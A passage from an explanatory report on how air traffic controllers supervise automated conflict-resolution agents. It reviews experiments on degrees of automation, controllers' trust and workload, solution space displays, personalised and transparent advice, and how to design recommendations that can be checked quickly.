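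Here *r* is the correlation between results from the same controller, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. Suppose six controllers each face ten failures and *r* is 0.3. The 60 trials then provide about as much information as 16 independent ones, so even if the controllers catch every failure, the true miss rate could be as high as about 17 percent. Testers can't estimate *r* from a test in which nobody misses a failure, so they have to assume a value or take it from earlier tests.

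The same arithmetic applies to each kind of error separately. If 60 successes are divided equally among missed conflicts, unsafe recommendations and advice without a margin, each kind has only 20, and the miss rate for any one of them could be as high as about 14 percent. Testers with few controllers may therefore learn more by concentrating on the error they think is most likely to get past the controller.

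Thackray and Touchstone thought that a definite answer might require long field studies, with infrequent failures introduced in real work or in very realistic simulations. Planting dangerous advice in live traffic would be hard to justify, so in practice such a study would have to use simulators, where controllers could work with the agent for weeks without knowing when or whether it would fail.

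## Dividing the work between controller and agent

Each failure trial tests only one way of sharing the work, and few organisations could afford to test many. Designers therefore need some idea beforehand of which arrangements will let the controller catch the agent's errors. Most research on this compares degrees of automation, meaning how much of the work the software does.

### Four stages of conflict work

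Researchers divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Software can do more or less of the work at each stage. For conflicts between aircraft, the range looks roughly like this.

| Stage | Less automation | More automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | Labels every aircraft with its height and speed | Hides aircraft that it classes as irrelevant |
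| Analyse | Highlights all pairs at the same level on converging paths | Picks out the pairs that will breach the separation minimum |
| Decide | Offers several clearances | Recommends one clearance |
| Act | Sends a clearance once the controller approves it | Sends a clearance without asking |

If nothing else changes, the degree of automation rises when software does more at one stage or extends into a later one. The ten-step scale described earlier measures only the decision stage, so it misses changes at the other stages.

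Some arrangements can't be ranked by how automated they are, because finding conflicts and suggesting clearances have no common unit of measurement. For example, one tool might find every conflict by itself but never suggest a solution, while another leaves the controller to find the conflicts and then suggests a few clearances.

### The lumberjack effect

The best-known prediction about degrees of automation is the lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. A higher degree of automation should improve performance and reduce workload while the software works, but make performance worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Three of them co-wrote that meta-analysis.

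Few of the 18 experiments reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. It then calculated how closely the rankings correlated with the degree of automation. A correlation of 1 would mean that a measure always rose with more automation, and −1 that it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
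|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages agree with the prediction, but individual experiments varied a good deal. With more automation, workload rose in two experiments and awareness improved in two, with one experiment showing both. The correlations measure how consistently automation helped or harmed people, but not by how much, so a delay of one second counts as much as a delay of a minute if both are statistically significant.

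The trade-off was steepest in six experiments comparing software that only analysed information with software that also selected or carried out actions. The correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, but the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, because there were no recovery figures for the other four.

The team's explanation was that people keep a better grasp of a situation when they choose the actions themselves, which fits the memory experiments described earlier. They advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from failure is a serious concern. But they found no degree of automation that brought benefits without drawbacks.

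### Highlighting conflicts or resolving them

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) compared software on either side of this boundary in a simplified air traffic control task. The participants were 204 students at the University of Western Australia, who typically had about eight aircraft in their sector at once. After learning to resolve conflicts by hand, each student worked three half-hour scenarios with a total of 30 conflicts and 18 near misses, in which two aircraft at the same level came close without breaching the separation minimum.

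For half of the students, the software highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same level on converging paths, and the student had to judge which pairs would come too close. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself. As soon as the student accepted the second aircraft of a pair into the sector, the software instructed one of the two to climb 1,000 feet and logged the instruction. Both versions dealt correctly with 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the same six, two in each scenario. The screen still showed the automation as active when it failed, so the students had to find the missed conflicts themselves.

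Students whose software resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the ones it missed than students whose software highlighted conflicts. The share of missed conflicts that students resolved did not differ significantly between the groups. The highlighting group also tried more often to separate aircraft that weren't in conflict, so some of its speed may reflect a greater readiness to act.

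The highlighting may also have made the failures easier to spot. The software normally marked every pair of aircraft converging at the same level, so an unmarked one was a sign of failure. Students in the other group had to tell the six conflicts the software had missed from 18 harmless pairs it had rightly left alone.

To intervene, students in both groups clicked on the two aircraft and the simulator made one climb, so nobody had to devise a clearance. The difference therefore seems to come from having to judge conflicts rather than solve them. No group had software that recommended a solution and waited for approval, so the experiment doesn't show how an advisory agent would compare. The researchers also didn't measure situational awareness, so the lumberjack explanation for the delay remains untested.

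### Workload, fatigue and trust

Every three minutes, the simulation paused and the students rated their workload, fatigue, engagement and trust in the automation from 1 to 10. The group whose software resolved conflicts trusted it more. Their workload and engagement were slightly lower, though Griffiths and colleagues treat both differences as trends rather than significant results. Fatigue was about the same in both groups.

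The researchers then tested whether a student's last two ratings before each failure predicted how the student would handle it. Students were 1.75 times less likely to resolve the missed conflict for each point their workload rose above their own average, and 1.40 times less likely for each point their fatigue did. Students who were more tired than the rest also did worse. A one-point rise in trust made success 1.36 times more likely. If these figures describe odds, as is usual for this kind of statistical model, a student who normally resolved 80 percent of missed conflicts would resolve about 70 percent after a one-point rise in workload.

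With both groups combined, none of the ratings predicted how quickly students responded. The degree of automation did not detectably change how well the ratings predicted performance.

The benefit of trust is surprising because complacency should have the opposite effect. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that students may have trusted the software more as they got better at predicting what it would do. When the researchers analysed the groups separately, they found the benefit only among students whose software highlighted pairs.

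In 2022, the same team had published an experiment with 102 students and the version that resolves conflicts, with quite different results. Students responded more slowly when their trust rose, particularly if they already trusted the software more than others did. Those students took nearly 10 seconds longer for each point that their trust rose. Students who were generally less tired than others responded about 5 seconds faster for each point that their fatigue rose, and workload had no effect.

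None of these findings were replicated in the comparable group in 2025. In that group, trust and fatigue predicted nothing, and students whose workload had risen were less likely to resolve missed conflicts. Both experiments drew on the same student population, and overall performance was about the same, but the 2025 students reported more workload and fatigue and had spent an hour judging conflicts before the main task.

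Responses were slower with more automation, which agrees with earlier findings, so designers can take this result fairly seriously. The ratings of trust and fatigue are a much weaker basis for predicting how a controller will cope, or for designing software that changes the division of work during a shift.

### Experts at realistic work

Only three of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis tested experts, so the trade-off might be partly a product of simple tasks and inexperienced people. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a test of the trade-off with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews followed realistic procedures with different degrees of automation. Their situational awareness improved as automation increased, and the expected effects on workload and performance during failures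 did not appear.

The two researchers advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones, and that nobody can reliably deduce their behavior from experiments.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear study was not a proper test. Their best objection is that a valve in the plant failed to close, while the automation, which helped crews carry out procedures, kept working throughout. The equivalent in air traffic control would be an aircraft that doesn't level off while the agent works as intended. A tool might well help people deal with a fault elsewhere, but we can't infer much from that about whether they would notice a fault in the tool.

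They also criticised the measure of awareness because it tested whether crews knew how important various plant readings were, rather than what the readings currently were. An experienced operator could partly answer questions about importance from general knowledge. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might also have missed a real decline in performance.

Two further objections are weaker. The crews' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation, but controllers have proved poor judges of their own awareness, and nuclear operators may be no better. The study also didn't measure routine performance, so it tested only half of the trade-off, but that doesn't explain why crews coped with failures equally well at every degree of automation.

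Wickens and colleagues accept that how automation affects professionals in real work is still an open question. Results from air traffic control are also mixed. Willems and Heiney's controllers lost awareness with more automation but still appeared to work better. Designers have good reason to expect slower recovery when an agent takes over decisions, but they have no reliable estimate of the delay for a working controller.

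### The agent finds conflicts and the controller resolves them

NASA tested this division in its 2015 simulation, in which the radar display stayed blank until the software found a conflict. In *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, Mercer, Gomez and colleagues combined the hour-long runs with others that lasted 20 minutes. Controllers issued a clearance within 30 seconds of detection for 49 percent of the conflicts the software found and 59 percent of those they found themselves. When at least one aircraft was climbing or descending, the figures fell to 36 and 43 percent. One plausible reason for the gap is that controllers who have been searching for conflicts already know something about the surrounding traffic.

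But in the hour-long runs alone, Mercer and colleagues found that the gap almost disappeared, with 51 percent for the software's conflicts and 53 percent for the controllers' own. They suggest that an hour of searching may have tired the controllers and slowed their responses. The timing wasn't quite comparable either, because the software logged each conflict at once, while controllers had to press a key, and anyone who pressed it late would have looked faster than they were. When the blank display came back on, aircraft labels sometimes overlapped, so the controller may have had to rearrange them first. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether leaving detection to software slows the controller down.

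Controllers rated their workload lower when the software found conflicts than when they found them themselves. On a scale from 1 to 6, the ratings were 1.7 and 2.5 in normal traffic, and 2.1 and 3.1 with 20 percent more traffic.

NASA did not score the quality of the clearances, but screen recordings suggest that controllers changed how they worked. When they searched for conflicts themselves, they fitted each clearance into a larger plan and sometimes waited so that a series of clearances would work better. When the software found the conflicts, they tended to fix each one as soon as it appeared, probably more often with a simple change of level. One advantage was that they rarely left a conflict until the last 200 seconds before the predicted breach, which they often did when working to their own plan. Awareness scores barely changed, so the main drawback seems to have been less planning.

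The blank display probably exaggerated that drawback. A controller who turned an aircraft to resolve a conflict could lose sight of it once the conflict was solved, and then had to switch the display back on by hand to return the flight to its route. Changing the aircraft's level was less trouble. NASA never intended the blank display as a practical design, and a real system would leave the traffic visible. Controllers could then go on planning, though they would have less reason to study aircraft that the software hadn't flagged.

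Neither NASA paper reports how controllers coped with conflicts that the software missed. Metzger and Parasuraman's results with an inaccurate aid suggest that missed conflicts are the main danger of dividing the work this way. Software that highlights all possible conflicts, as it did for half of the Australian students, may reduce this danger because the controller still judges each pair of aircraft, but it also saves less work.

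### The agent recommends and the controller approves

An advisory agent tells the controller about every conflict it finds, but it also chooses the solution. This crosses the boundary where the meta-analysis showed the steepest trade-off. The controller's freedom to change the advice may soften the effect. In one simulation, pilots who could accept or modify the software's solution to a conflict, and pilots who worked out their own, had better situational awareness than pilots who had to carry out the software's solution as given. However, this freedom is unlikely to help a controller who never considers changing the advice.

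De Rooij sees problems beyond lost awareness in gradually automating more of the work on every flight. Controllers may also face sudden peaks in workload, lose skills, get bored and find the job less satisfying. They share authority over each aircraft with the agent, so they have to follow the agent's planned actions as well as the flight.

Requiring approval lets the controller stop a bad clearance before the pilot hears it. If traffic is too heavy for the controller to check each recommendation, the requirement delays good clearances and stops few bad ones.

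### The agent takes whole flights

Maastricht plans to give an agent complete control of some flights and leave the rest to the controller. De Rooij and colleagues describe an agent that would keep its flights apart and clear them to their planned exit points and levels. The controller would remain responsible for the whole sector and could take back any flight at any time. Controllers would do all the work for the flights they kept, so they would still practise every part of the job.

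The agent has to take more than the easiest flights to make much difference. A proposal from the 1990s would have put problem-free flights in a separate group, but this was unlikely to relieve controllers much because they already give those flights little attention. De Rooij and colleagues therefore concluded that the agent should also take some flights that need instructions.

In de Rooij's first simulator experiment, six controllers could hand flights to the agent and take them back as they wished. Software suggested which flights to delegate, but the controllers mostly ignored its suggestions. Most also rejected a geographical split, in which the agent handles all traffic in one sector and the controller handles all traffic in another. They preferred to divide flights according to how the flights interact with each other.

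That requires a way to judge how difficult each flight is. In a later experiment, de Rooij added single flights to real traffic scenes and asked controllers to rate their complexity. Individual ratings differed, but controllers reliably identified the simplest and most complex flights. A designer may therefore not need to adjust the allocation to each controller's preferences.

### Conflicts between the two groups

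This division is weakest in mixed conflicts, which are between a flight the agent directs and one the controller directs. Controllers in the first experiment seemed to pay less attention to flights they had delegated, and de Rooij and colleagues suspect that such flights drop out of the controller's mental picture of the traffic. If so, before clearing a northbound flight to climb through 35,000 feet, the controller would have to study the agent's eastbound flight at that level afresh.

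De Rooij and colleagues describe several ways to handle such a conflict. The controller can solve it alone. The controller can also delegate the northbound flight to the agent, but the agent may then give that flight further, unrelated clearances. The agent can propose a solution, but the controller then again has the problem of checking advice. Or the agent can move only its own flight, which saves the controller work but may give the eastbound flight an unnecessary detour when stopping the northbound flight's climb would have been simpler.

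Mixed conflicts could be very common if software chose flights at random. If it delegates a share *p* of a large number of flights, and every pair is equally likely to conflict, the share of conflicts that are mixed is:

mixed share = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

| Flights delegated | Conflicts between the controller's flights | Mixed conflicts | Conflicts between the agent's flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 64 percent | 32 percent | 4 percent |
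| 50 percent | 25 percent | 50 percent | 25 percent |
| 80 percent | 4 percent | 32 percent | 64 percent |

Delegating half of the flights this way would leave the controller responsible for at least one aircraft in three-quarters of conflicts. Half of all conflicts would be mixed, involving one of the controller's flights and a delegated flight that the controller had probably stopped following. This supports the controllers' preference for allocating flights by their interactions, because mixed conflicts become rarer if flights likely to meet are assigned together, either to the controller or to the agent.

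De Rooij's final and most realistic experiment compared this kind of allocation, based on interactions, with a simpler one based on traffic flows. Controllers preferred the interaction-based allocation, and it made the traffic slightly more efficient. De Rooij also concluded that the agent must be able to give the same instructions as a controller and know the same agreements with neighbouring sectors. Otherwise the two will work to different constraints and create avoidable mixed conflicts.

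Better displays could help with the mixed conflicts that remain. At Maastricht, the coordinating controller can put a possible conflict on a list for the executive controller, and de Rooij and colleagues suggest the agent could do the same. When the coordinating controller sends a clearance by data link, the changed item lights up briefly in the aircraft's label. The agent's clearances could appear the same way, which might be enough if the allocation itself keeps controllers involved.

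A designer can't expect the controller to catch many of the agent's mistakes with its own flights, including conflicts between two of them, because the arrangement saves work by letting the controller follow those flights less closely.

### Choosing a division

More automation can be safer despite the lumberjack effect, because controllers also make mistakes in the work they keep. Suppose software misses 10 of 10,000 conflicts. If it only highlights possible conflicts, the controller overlooks 1 of those 10 and misjudges 20 of the other 9,990, leaving 21 unresolved. If the software also resolves the conflicts it detects, the controller overlooks 3 of the 10 it misses instead of 1, but the total left unresolved falls from 21 to 3.

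If the software misses 100 conflicts instead, about 30 go unresolved either way. If it misses more than that, highlighting is safer. These rates are invented, and conflict alerts would catch some of the failures, but the example shows why designers need to know both how often the agent errs and how people respond to its errors.

Highlighting possible conflicts is the more cautious choice when the agent's error rate is still uncertain, because the controller still judges the traffic and chooses the clearances. A designer who mainly wants to reduce workload could let the agent do all the detection, but would need good evidence that it rarely misses a conflict. Recommendations suit conflicts that the agent finds many minutes ahead, because the controller then has time to check the advice and replace it.

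Delegating whole flights makes most sense when the agent can handle them safely without close supervision and those flights seldom interact with the controller's own traffic. A quiet night sector with mostly level flights suits this better than a busy one full of climbing and descending aircraft. De Rooij suggests combining approaches, so that software supports the controller on some flights while the agent handles others completely.

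Failure trials should concentrate on the errors that the chosen division of work makes hardest to catch. For software that finds conflicts, the hardest error to catch is a conflicting pair it never flags. For an advisory agent, it is a plausible clearance that leaves no margin. When the agent has its own flights, testers should include a conflict between one of the controller's flights and one that the controller handed to the agent some time ago.

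## Designing advice that can be checked quickly

The way an agent presents its advice can affect how easily a controller spots a plausible but poor clearance. A good presentation lets the controller find the problem while a correction would still preserve separation, without solving the whole conflict again. If checking the advice takes as long as solving the conflict, busy controllers will probably skip the check.

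### One recommended turn

Suppose a northbound and an eastbound flight are both level at 35,000 feet and flying at 480 knots. Their tracks cross 40 nautical miles ahead of each, so both will reach the crossing point in five minutes. The agent recommends turning the northbound flight 15 degrees left, to pass behind the eastbound one. If the turn takes effect after 30 seconds, the two will pass about 6.6 nautical miles apart.

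That is enough for these two aircraft, provided they fly as the agent expects. The controller has more to check than that.

| What to check | What could be wrong | What would help the controller see it |
|---|---|---|
| The pair itself | The eastbound flight is doing 440 knots, so the two pass just under 5 miles apart | The predicted distance and the speeds behind it |
| Other traffic | A third flight at 35,000 feet lies on the new heading | Unsafe headings marked around the aircraft |
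| Sector exit | The northbound flight is about 8 miles west of its route when the two pass, perhaps in a military area | The new path drawn to the point where the flight rejoins its route |
| Aircraft performance | The aircraft responds late, and a turn that takes effect after 97 seconds leaves less than 5 miles | The latest time at which the turn still works |
| Weather | The new heading leads into a thunderstorm, and the pilot refuses it | Storms drawn on the same map as the new path |

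For a computer, checking a solution is much less work than finding one. With eleven aircraft in the sector, testing one heading for one aircraft takes ten comparisons, while testing eighteen headings for each of the two aircraft takes 360. Controllers instead try a standard solution or two, so, as de Rooij points out, a thorough check may take them as long as finding their own answer.

The designer therefore has to make the advice quicker for a person to check. This is easier because the controller only needs to know whether the advised clearance is good enough, not whether a better one exists. The controller also has some time to check in this example. After rejecting the advice, the controller can still order a 30-degree turn up to about 167 seconds after the start, if the aircraft turns instantly, compared with 48 seconds in the head-on conflict described earlier.

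### Drawing the safe and unsafe headings

The solution space diagram, which researchers at Delft University of Technology have used in many experiments, answers the question about other traffic almost directly. It opens around the aircraft that the controller selects, with a ring for that aircraft's slowest and fastest speeds. The software then fills in the unsafe areas:

1. It draws a circle with a radius of 5 miles around another aircraft.
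2. It draws the two lines from the selected aircraft that just touch this circle. If the selected aircraft's motion relative to the other one points between these lines, the two will come too close.
3. It shifts the resulting wedge by the other aircraft's speed and direction, so that the controller can compare it with the selected aircraft's actual speed and heading.
4. It repeats these steps for the other aircraft nearby.

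The angle between each side of the wedge and the line joining the two aircraft depends on how far apart they are:

sin(angle) = 5 ÷ distance in miles

The angle is about 5 degrees at 57 miles, the distance between the two flights in the example, and about 14 degrees at 20 miles, so closer aircraft rule out more headings.

An arrow shows the selected aircraft's current speed and heading. If the tip lies inside another aircraft's wedge, the two are in conflict. A recommended turn moves the tip, and the controller can see whether it lands in a clear area, how close it is to the edge, and whether it has entered a third aircraft's wedge. The controller still has to look elsewhere for weather and climbing traffic.

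Displays like this are called ecological, after an approach Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed for industrial plants in the early 1990s. They show the limits any solution must stay within and leave the choice to the operator. The LORD tool at Maastricht uses the same idea but doesn't add an agent's recommendation.

### When the display contains the same error

Bad advice looks safe on a diagram that uses the same wrong data as the agent. Aircraft broadcast their own positions, and field studies have found these reports up to 7.5 miles from the radar position, often because the messages arrive late. If the eastbound flight's reports lagged by that much, the software would predict that the two flights would miss each other by about 5.3 miles when they were on course to collide. Neither the software nor the diagram would show a conflict.

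In *Ecological Interface Design*, Bijsterbosch studied how sensor failures like this affect decisions in air traffic control. In an experiment at Delft, sixteen students and staff supervised software that recommended turns and speed changes. None was a professional controller, but all knew the diagram well. The software carried out each recommendation after 30 seconds unless the participant rejected it. The simulation ran at three times normal speed, so the traffic advanced by 90 seconds in that time.

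The radar display used correct positions, while the diagram used the positions that each aircraft reported. In the runs with a fault, one aircraft's reported position lagged by 7.5 miles, which made three of the four recommendations wrong. Participants could discover the fault by noticing that a wedge in the diagram didn't line up with its aircraft. For eight of them, the software made this comparison easier by highlighting the matching aircraft when they clicked on a wedge, and the matching wedge when they pointed at an aircraft.

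In complex traffic, participants with the highlighting identified the faulty aircraft and explained the error significantly more often than those without it. They also rejected more of the wrong advice, but that difference was not statistically significant, and both groups often accepted wrong advice. In simple traffic with a fault, the highlighting made them slower to respond. Participants used it to open more diagrams and study more of the traffic, whereas the researchers had expected it to save time.

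Whether participants accepted or rejected a recommendation was a poor measure of what they had noticed. They could only control an aircraft once it had received a recommendation, so many used the "accept" and "reject" buttons to gain control of it and then gave it their own clearance. Only six of the sixteen participants worked as the designers had intended. The "accept" button was also above the "reject" button, which may have encouraged people to accept. Counting only acceptances would have hidden much of the benefit of the highlighting.

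The experiment is modest evidence for the design, because the groups were small, the statistical results were borderline, and all the aircraft flew at one level. The fault also spoiled three in four recommendations, which made it much easier to suspect than a rare fault would be. But the experiment shows why a check needs an independent source of information. If the radar display and the diagram had used the same reports, highlighting would not have exposed the error.

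Distance also makes the lag harder to see. The Delft researchers calculated that beyond 50 miles, a 7.5-mile lag makes no visible difference to the diagram. The two flights in the example start 57 miles apart, so for about the first 35 seconds even a controller who studied the diagram carefully would see nothing wrong. Software could compare the two positions and warn of any large difference, which would be more reliable than asking a person to judge the angle of a wedge.

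A 2000 experiment by Burns on power plant displays suggests a further trade-off. People noticed faults fastest when the display did little to combine related information, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately when it combined the most. A controller with less than a minute may only need to know that something is wrong, since any safe clearance will do, but someone deciding whether to keep using the agent for the rest of the shift needs the diagnosis.

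### Tools that controllers can choose to use

The highlighting was optional, and people used it in very different ways. The quickest method is to click on the wedges nearest the recommended heading, which narrows the search to one or two aircraft. The researchers deliberately didn't teach this, and only three of the eight participants found it. Two of those three were among the very few people in the experiment who rejected nearly all the wrong advice. Most of the others pointed at one aircraft after another, which takes longer when traffic is spread across the sector.

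With only three people, the method may not have caused the difference, since careful participants might both find better methods and catch more errors. Still, teaching it would take little effort.

Controllers may also not use an optional tool. In the first FAA test of a resolution tool, those who had a free choice mostly didn't use it. People use a tool for checking advice when they already have doubts, so they are unlikely to check a recommendation that seems plausible.

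Maastricht's tool shows how close two aircraft will get, but the controller has to pick the pair first, so it doesn't help a controller who never thinks of a third aircraft. A designer could instead have the system run the check automatically whenever the controller is about to approve a clearance, and show the closest aircraft on the new heading. The check would then not depend on a controller, who may be busy or complacent, deciding to run it. Controllers could still use the tool for questions the designer hadn't anticipated.

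### Showing height from the side

A vertical situation display shows the traffic from the side, with height on one axis, so the controller can see where a slowly climbing aircraft will reach another aircraft's level. A map of headings doesn't show this.

In the earlier example, the agent recommended climbing straight to 37,000 feet. If the display drew one line for the expected climb and another for a slower climb, the controller could see that the first passes safely above the eastbound flight and the second runs into it. This would show, without any arithmetic, that the advice depends on the rate of climb. If the display drew only the expected climb, the advice would look safe.

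Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display*, tested a side view with an aid that recommended solutions to conflicts. The aid improved conflict resolution by 13.7 percent and cut workload by 46.4 percent compared with manual work. The side view also reduced workload and improved situational awareness. When the aid first failed, the awareness that the side view supported offset the performance loss by 30 percent.

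This is the most encouraging result for any of these displays, because it concerns a first failure. It also suggests that a display can add information without adding work. But if 30 percent is the share of the loss that the display recovered, most of the loss remained. A designer also can't tell from a percentage of a group's performance how many people would approve a dangerous clearance.

### Advice that matches the controller's own methods

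Controllers can reject good advice. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* gives two possible reasons: controllers can't see what the software is doing and why, or they would have solved the problem differently. Designers have tried to address the second reason by making advice resemble the controller's own solutions.

Researchers call this resemblance strategic conformance. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors of Automation Acceptance* defines it as how closely the automation's problem-solving style matches the individual's, in both the solution and the reasoning behind it. In the crossing example, the agent's advice would be conformal for a controller who usually turns the northbound flight behind the eastbound one, but not for one who usually changes an aircraft's level.

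The MUFASA project tested the idea with sixteen professional controllers, who first solved conflicts by hand. The researchers later showed them advice that supposedly came from software. Some of this advice was conformal, meaning that it replayed the controller's own earlier solution, in traffic that the researchers had disguised. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, report that controllers accepted conformal advice more often, agreed with it more and responded to it faster than other advice.

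Yet controllers also rejected 61 of 256 replays of their own solutions, or 23.8 percent, according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*. A suspected reason in the follow-up project was that people solve the same problem differently at different times, and the project found four distinct patterns of consistency among controllers. Some controllers may also have disliked the idea of advice from a computer, whatever it recommended.

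If controllers reject almost a quarter of solutions they once chose themselves, then a controller who rejects a quarter of an agent's bad advice may not have noticed anything wrong with it. Testers need to know how often the same controllers reject good advice before they can treat a rejection as a detected error.

### Explanations and the MAHALO trials

The other common remedy is transparency, meaning how far the software reveals the workings behind its advice. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* calls advice that is both familiar and well explained "perfect AI", and unfamiliar advice with a good explanation "peculiar AI". However, the paper describes advice that matches the controller's style as "doing the right thing", which assumes that the controller's usual solution is right in the case at hand.

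MAHALO, a later European project, tested both remedies with machine-learned advice. Westin, Borst and colleagues describe the trials in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Of the 34 controllers who took part in Italy and Sweden, 32 provided usable data. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an agent that handled routine work and recommended a heading whenever it found a conflict.

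The agent gave three kinds of advice. Personal advice imitated the individual controller, group advice imitated the controllers as a whole, and optimised advice was designed for safe separation with little deviation from the route, regardless of their habits. The researchers had hoped to train a separate model for each controller but had too little data, so they built the personal advice from patterns in each controller's solutions.

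The agent also presented its advice in three ways. The simplest was a line showing the new heading. The next added a solution space diagram, and the most detailed also added text that explained the solution and gave its target separation. Controllers could accept the advice, adjust the heading or choose a different kind of clearance. Only controllers in Sweden could reject it outright.

Agreement with the advice depended on the country and the traffic.

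| Trial | Advice that controllers agreed with more | Advice that they agreed with less |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, scenario A | Optimised | Personal and group |
| Italy, scenario B | No overall difference | No overall difference |
| Sweden, scenario A | Personal and optimised | Group |
| Sweden, scenario B | Personal and group | Optimised |

These results don't show that personal advice is generally more acceptable, although Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation helps. One reason may be that the advice was only weakly personalised. The researchers had only six solutions from each controller for each conflict, and most controllers varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much. The optimised advice also differed by country, coming early in Italy with a target separation of 6.6 or 7.7 miles, and later in Sweden with a target of more than 10.

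Controllers' preferred separation explained their reactions better. Those who normally left about as much room as the optimised advice tended to respond to it more favourably. In Italian scenario B, with the full explanation, half of these controllers left the planned separation unchanged, while the median change among those with different preferences was 2.57 miles. Letting each controller set a preferred margin above a fixed safe minimum might therefore provide most of the benefit of personalised advice without the agent having to learn anyone's habits.

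Explanations had no significant overall effect on any of the seven measures, including response time. If anything, controllers responded less favourably when they had more information. Westin and colleagues suggest that the explanation made it easier for controllers to see that the agent was aiming for a different separation from the one they wanted. They argue that designers should judge transparency by whether it helps people decide if advice suits the situation, not by whether people agree more.

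That is a better goal, but MAHALO doesn't show whether the explanations achieved it, because controllers rated their own understanding of the advice and they are poor judges of what they know. There is little other evidence. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* found six experiments in which people responded to an agent's proposals, about a third of those it covered. Participants worked as air traffic controllers in only one of the six.

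The content of an explanation probably matters more than its length. A common way to explain a neural network's answer is to colour the parts of the input image that most influenced it. This may help a developer, but a controller can't use it to check whether the third aircraft is clear. A more useful explanation of the recommended turn would be that the flight will pass 6.6 miles behind the eastbound one if the turn takes effect within 30 seconds and both hold 480 knots. The controller can check each condition. This preference follows from the list of things the controller has to verify, but MAHALO did not compare the two kinds of explanation.

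### Accepting advice and catching errors

From the start, this line of research focused mainly on acceptance. Westin's (2017) doctoral thesis, *Strategic Conformance*, explores whether controllers will accept automation that adapts to the individual. Acceptance matters because controllers who distrust a sound tool will not use it. But neither MUFASA nor MAHALO was designed to measure how often controllers catch dangerous advice, and controllers can accept a design that makes errors harder to catch.

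Suppose an agent makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 200 are bad. When the advice is in an unfamiliar style, controllers accept 80 percent of the good recommendations and 50 percent of the bad ones. When the agent adopts the controllers' own style, they accept 95 percent of the good ones and 75 percent of the bad ones. Overall acceptance rises from 79 to 95 percent, which looks like a success, but controllers also approve 150 bad recommendations instead of 100. These figures are invented, and familiar advice could just as well help controllers reject more bad recommendations, so only a test with planted errors would show which effect it has.

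A controller who recognises a standard solution can compare it with many similar cases and might quickly notice what is different about the current one. Faster responses also leave more of the intervention window for a correction. But a familiar solution gives the controller less reason to check it carefully, which could encourage automation bias.

An agent that imitates a controller may also imitate that controller's mistakes. If a controller tends to clear climbing flights straight to their cruising level without allowing for a slow climb, a model trained on that controller would learn to recommend the same thing to the person least likely to object. An agent trained on the whole group would reproduce only the more common mistakes, while an optimised agent would make different mistakes, which a controller might find easier to see. Some difference between the agent and the controller is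 useful if the controller is there to catch the agent's errors.

A designer can keep some of the benefit of familiarity by matching the controller's style only where it doesn't affect safety. In the crossing example, either flight could turn behind the other, so the agent could follow the controller's preference. It shouldn't skip the check on the third aircraft, even if the controller prefers to.

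The NATS tests and the work by Griffiths, Zou and their colleagues, all from 2025 and 2026, did not test whether people catch faults in an agent's recommendations.

### How many options to offer, and when

In the Delft experiment, showing the controller all the safe headings conflicted with recommending one of them. The more options participants could see, the more reasons they had to prefer something other than the agent's choice. Some were frustrated because the best solution seemed to involve an aircraft they weren't allowed to control. If the agent's advice is usually good, such disagreements waste time. But a controller who never sees an alternative may approve a poor clearance because they have nothing to compare it with.

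Offering two or three clearances is a compromise. In the crossing example, the agent might offer the 15-degree turn, a turn for the eastbound flight and a change of level. The controller would have to choose, which takes more thought than pressing "accept", and could pick the option that depends on the fewest assumptions. But checking three clearances thoroughly takes longer than checking one. Controllers might also check only the first on the list, so the order could matter, as the position of the "accept" button may have at Delft.

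Offering several options gives little protection against an error that affects all of them. If the agent has the wrong position for the eastbound flight, all the turns it offers may be wrong in the same way. The level change would be safer, since it doesn't depend on exactly where the two aircraft are. Three slightly different headings are therefore less useful than options that rest on different assumptions.

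The system could also hold back the agent's advice until the controller has formed a plan. The controller might choose to turn the northbound flight 20 degrees, and only then see that the agent recommends 15. This should help preserve the controller's picture of the traffic, and makes it harder to adopt the agent's mistake unthinkingly. But the controller does nearly all the work, so the agent becomes more a second opinion than a way to save labour.

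The two plans would also often differ even when both were sound. Controllers in MUFASA rejected nearly a quarter of their own past solutions, so an alert for every difference would soon become a nuisance. The software could ignore a difference of 5 degrees between two safe turns and prompt a second look only when one of the plans would fail under a plausible delay or change of speed.

Whether the controller has time to form a plan before seeing the advice depends on the conflict. Suppose forming a plan takes 45 seconds, as in the NASA simulation, and judging the advice takes another 17.7, as in the later FAA test. A controller facing the crossing flights would still have more than a minute and a half to order a 30-degree turn. In the head-on conflict, with 48 seconds available, the advice would appear with three seconds left. An agent should therefore hold back its advice only for conflicts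 it finds several minutes ahead, and show it at once when time is short.

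## Keeping the controller able to take over

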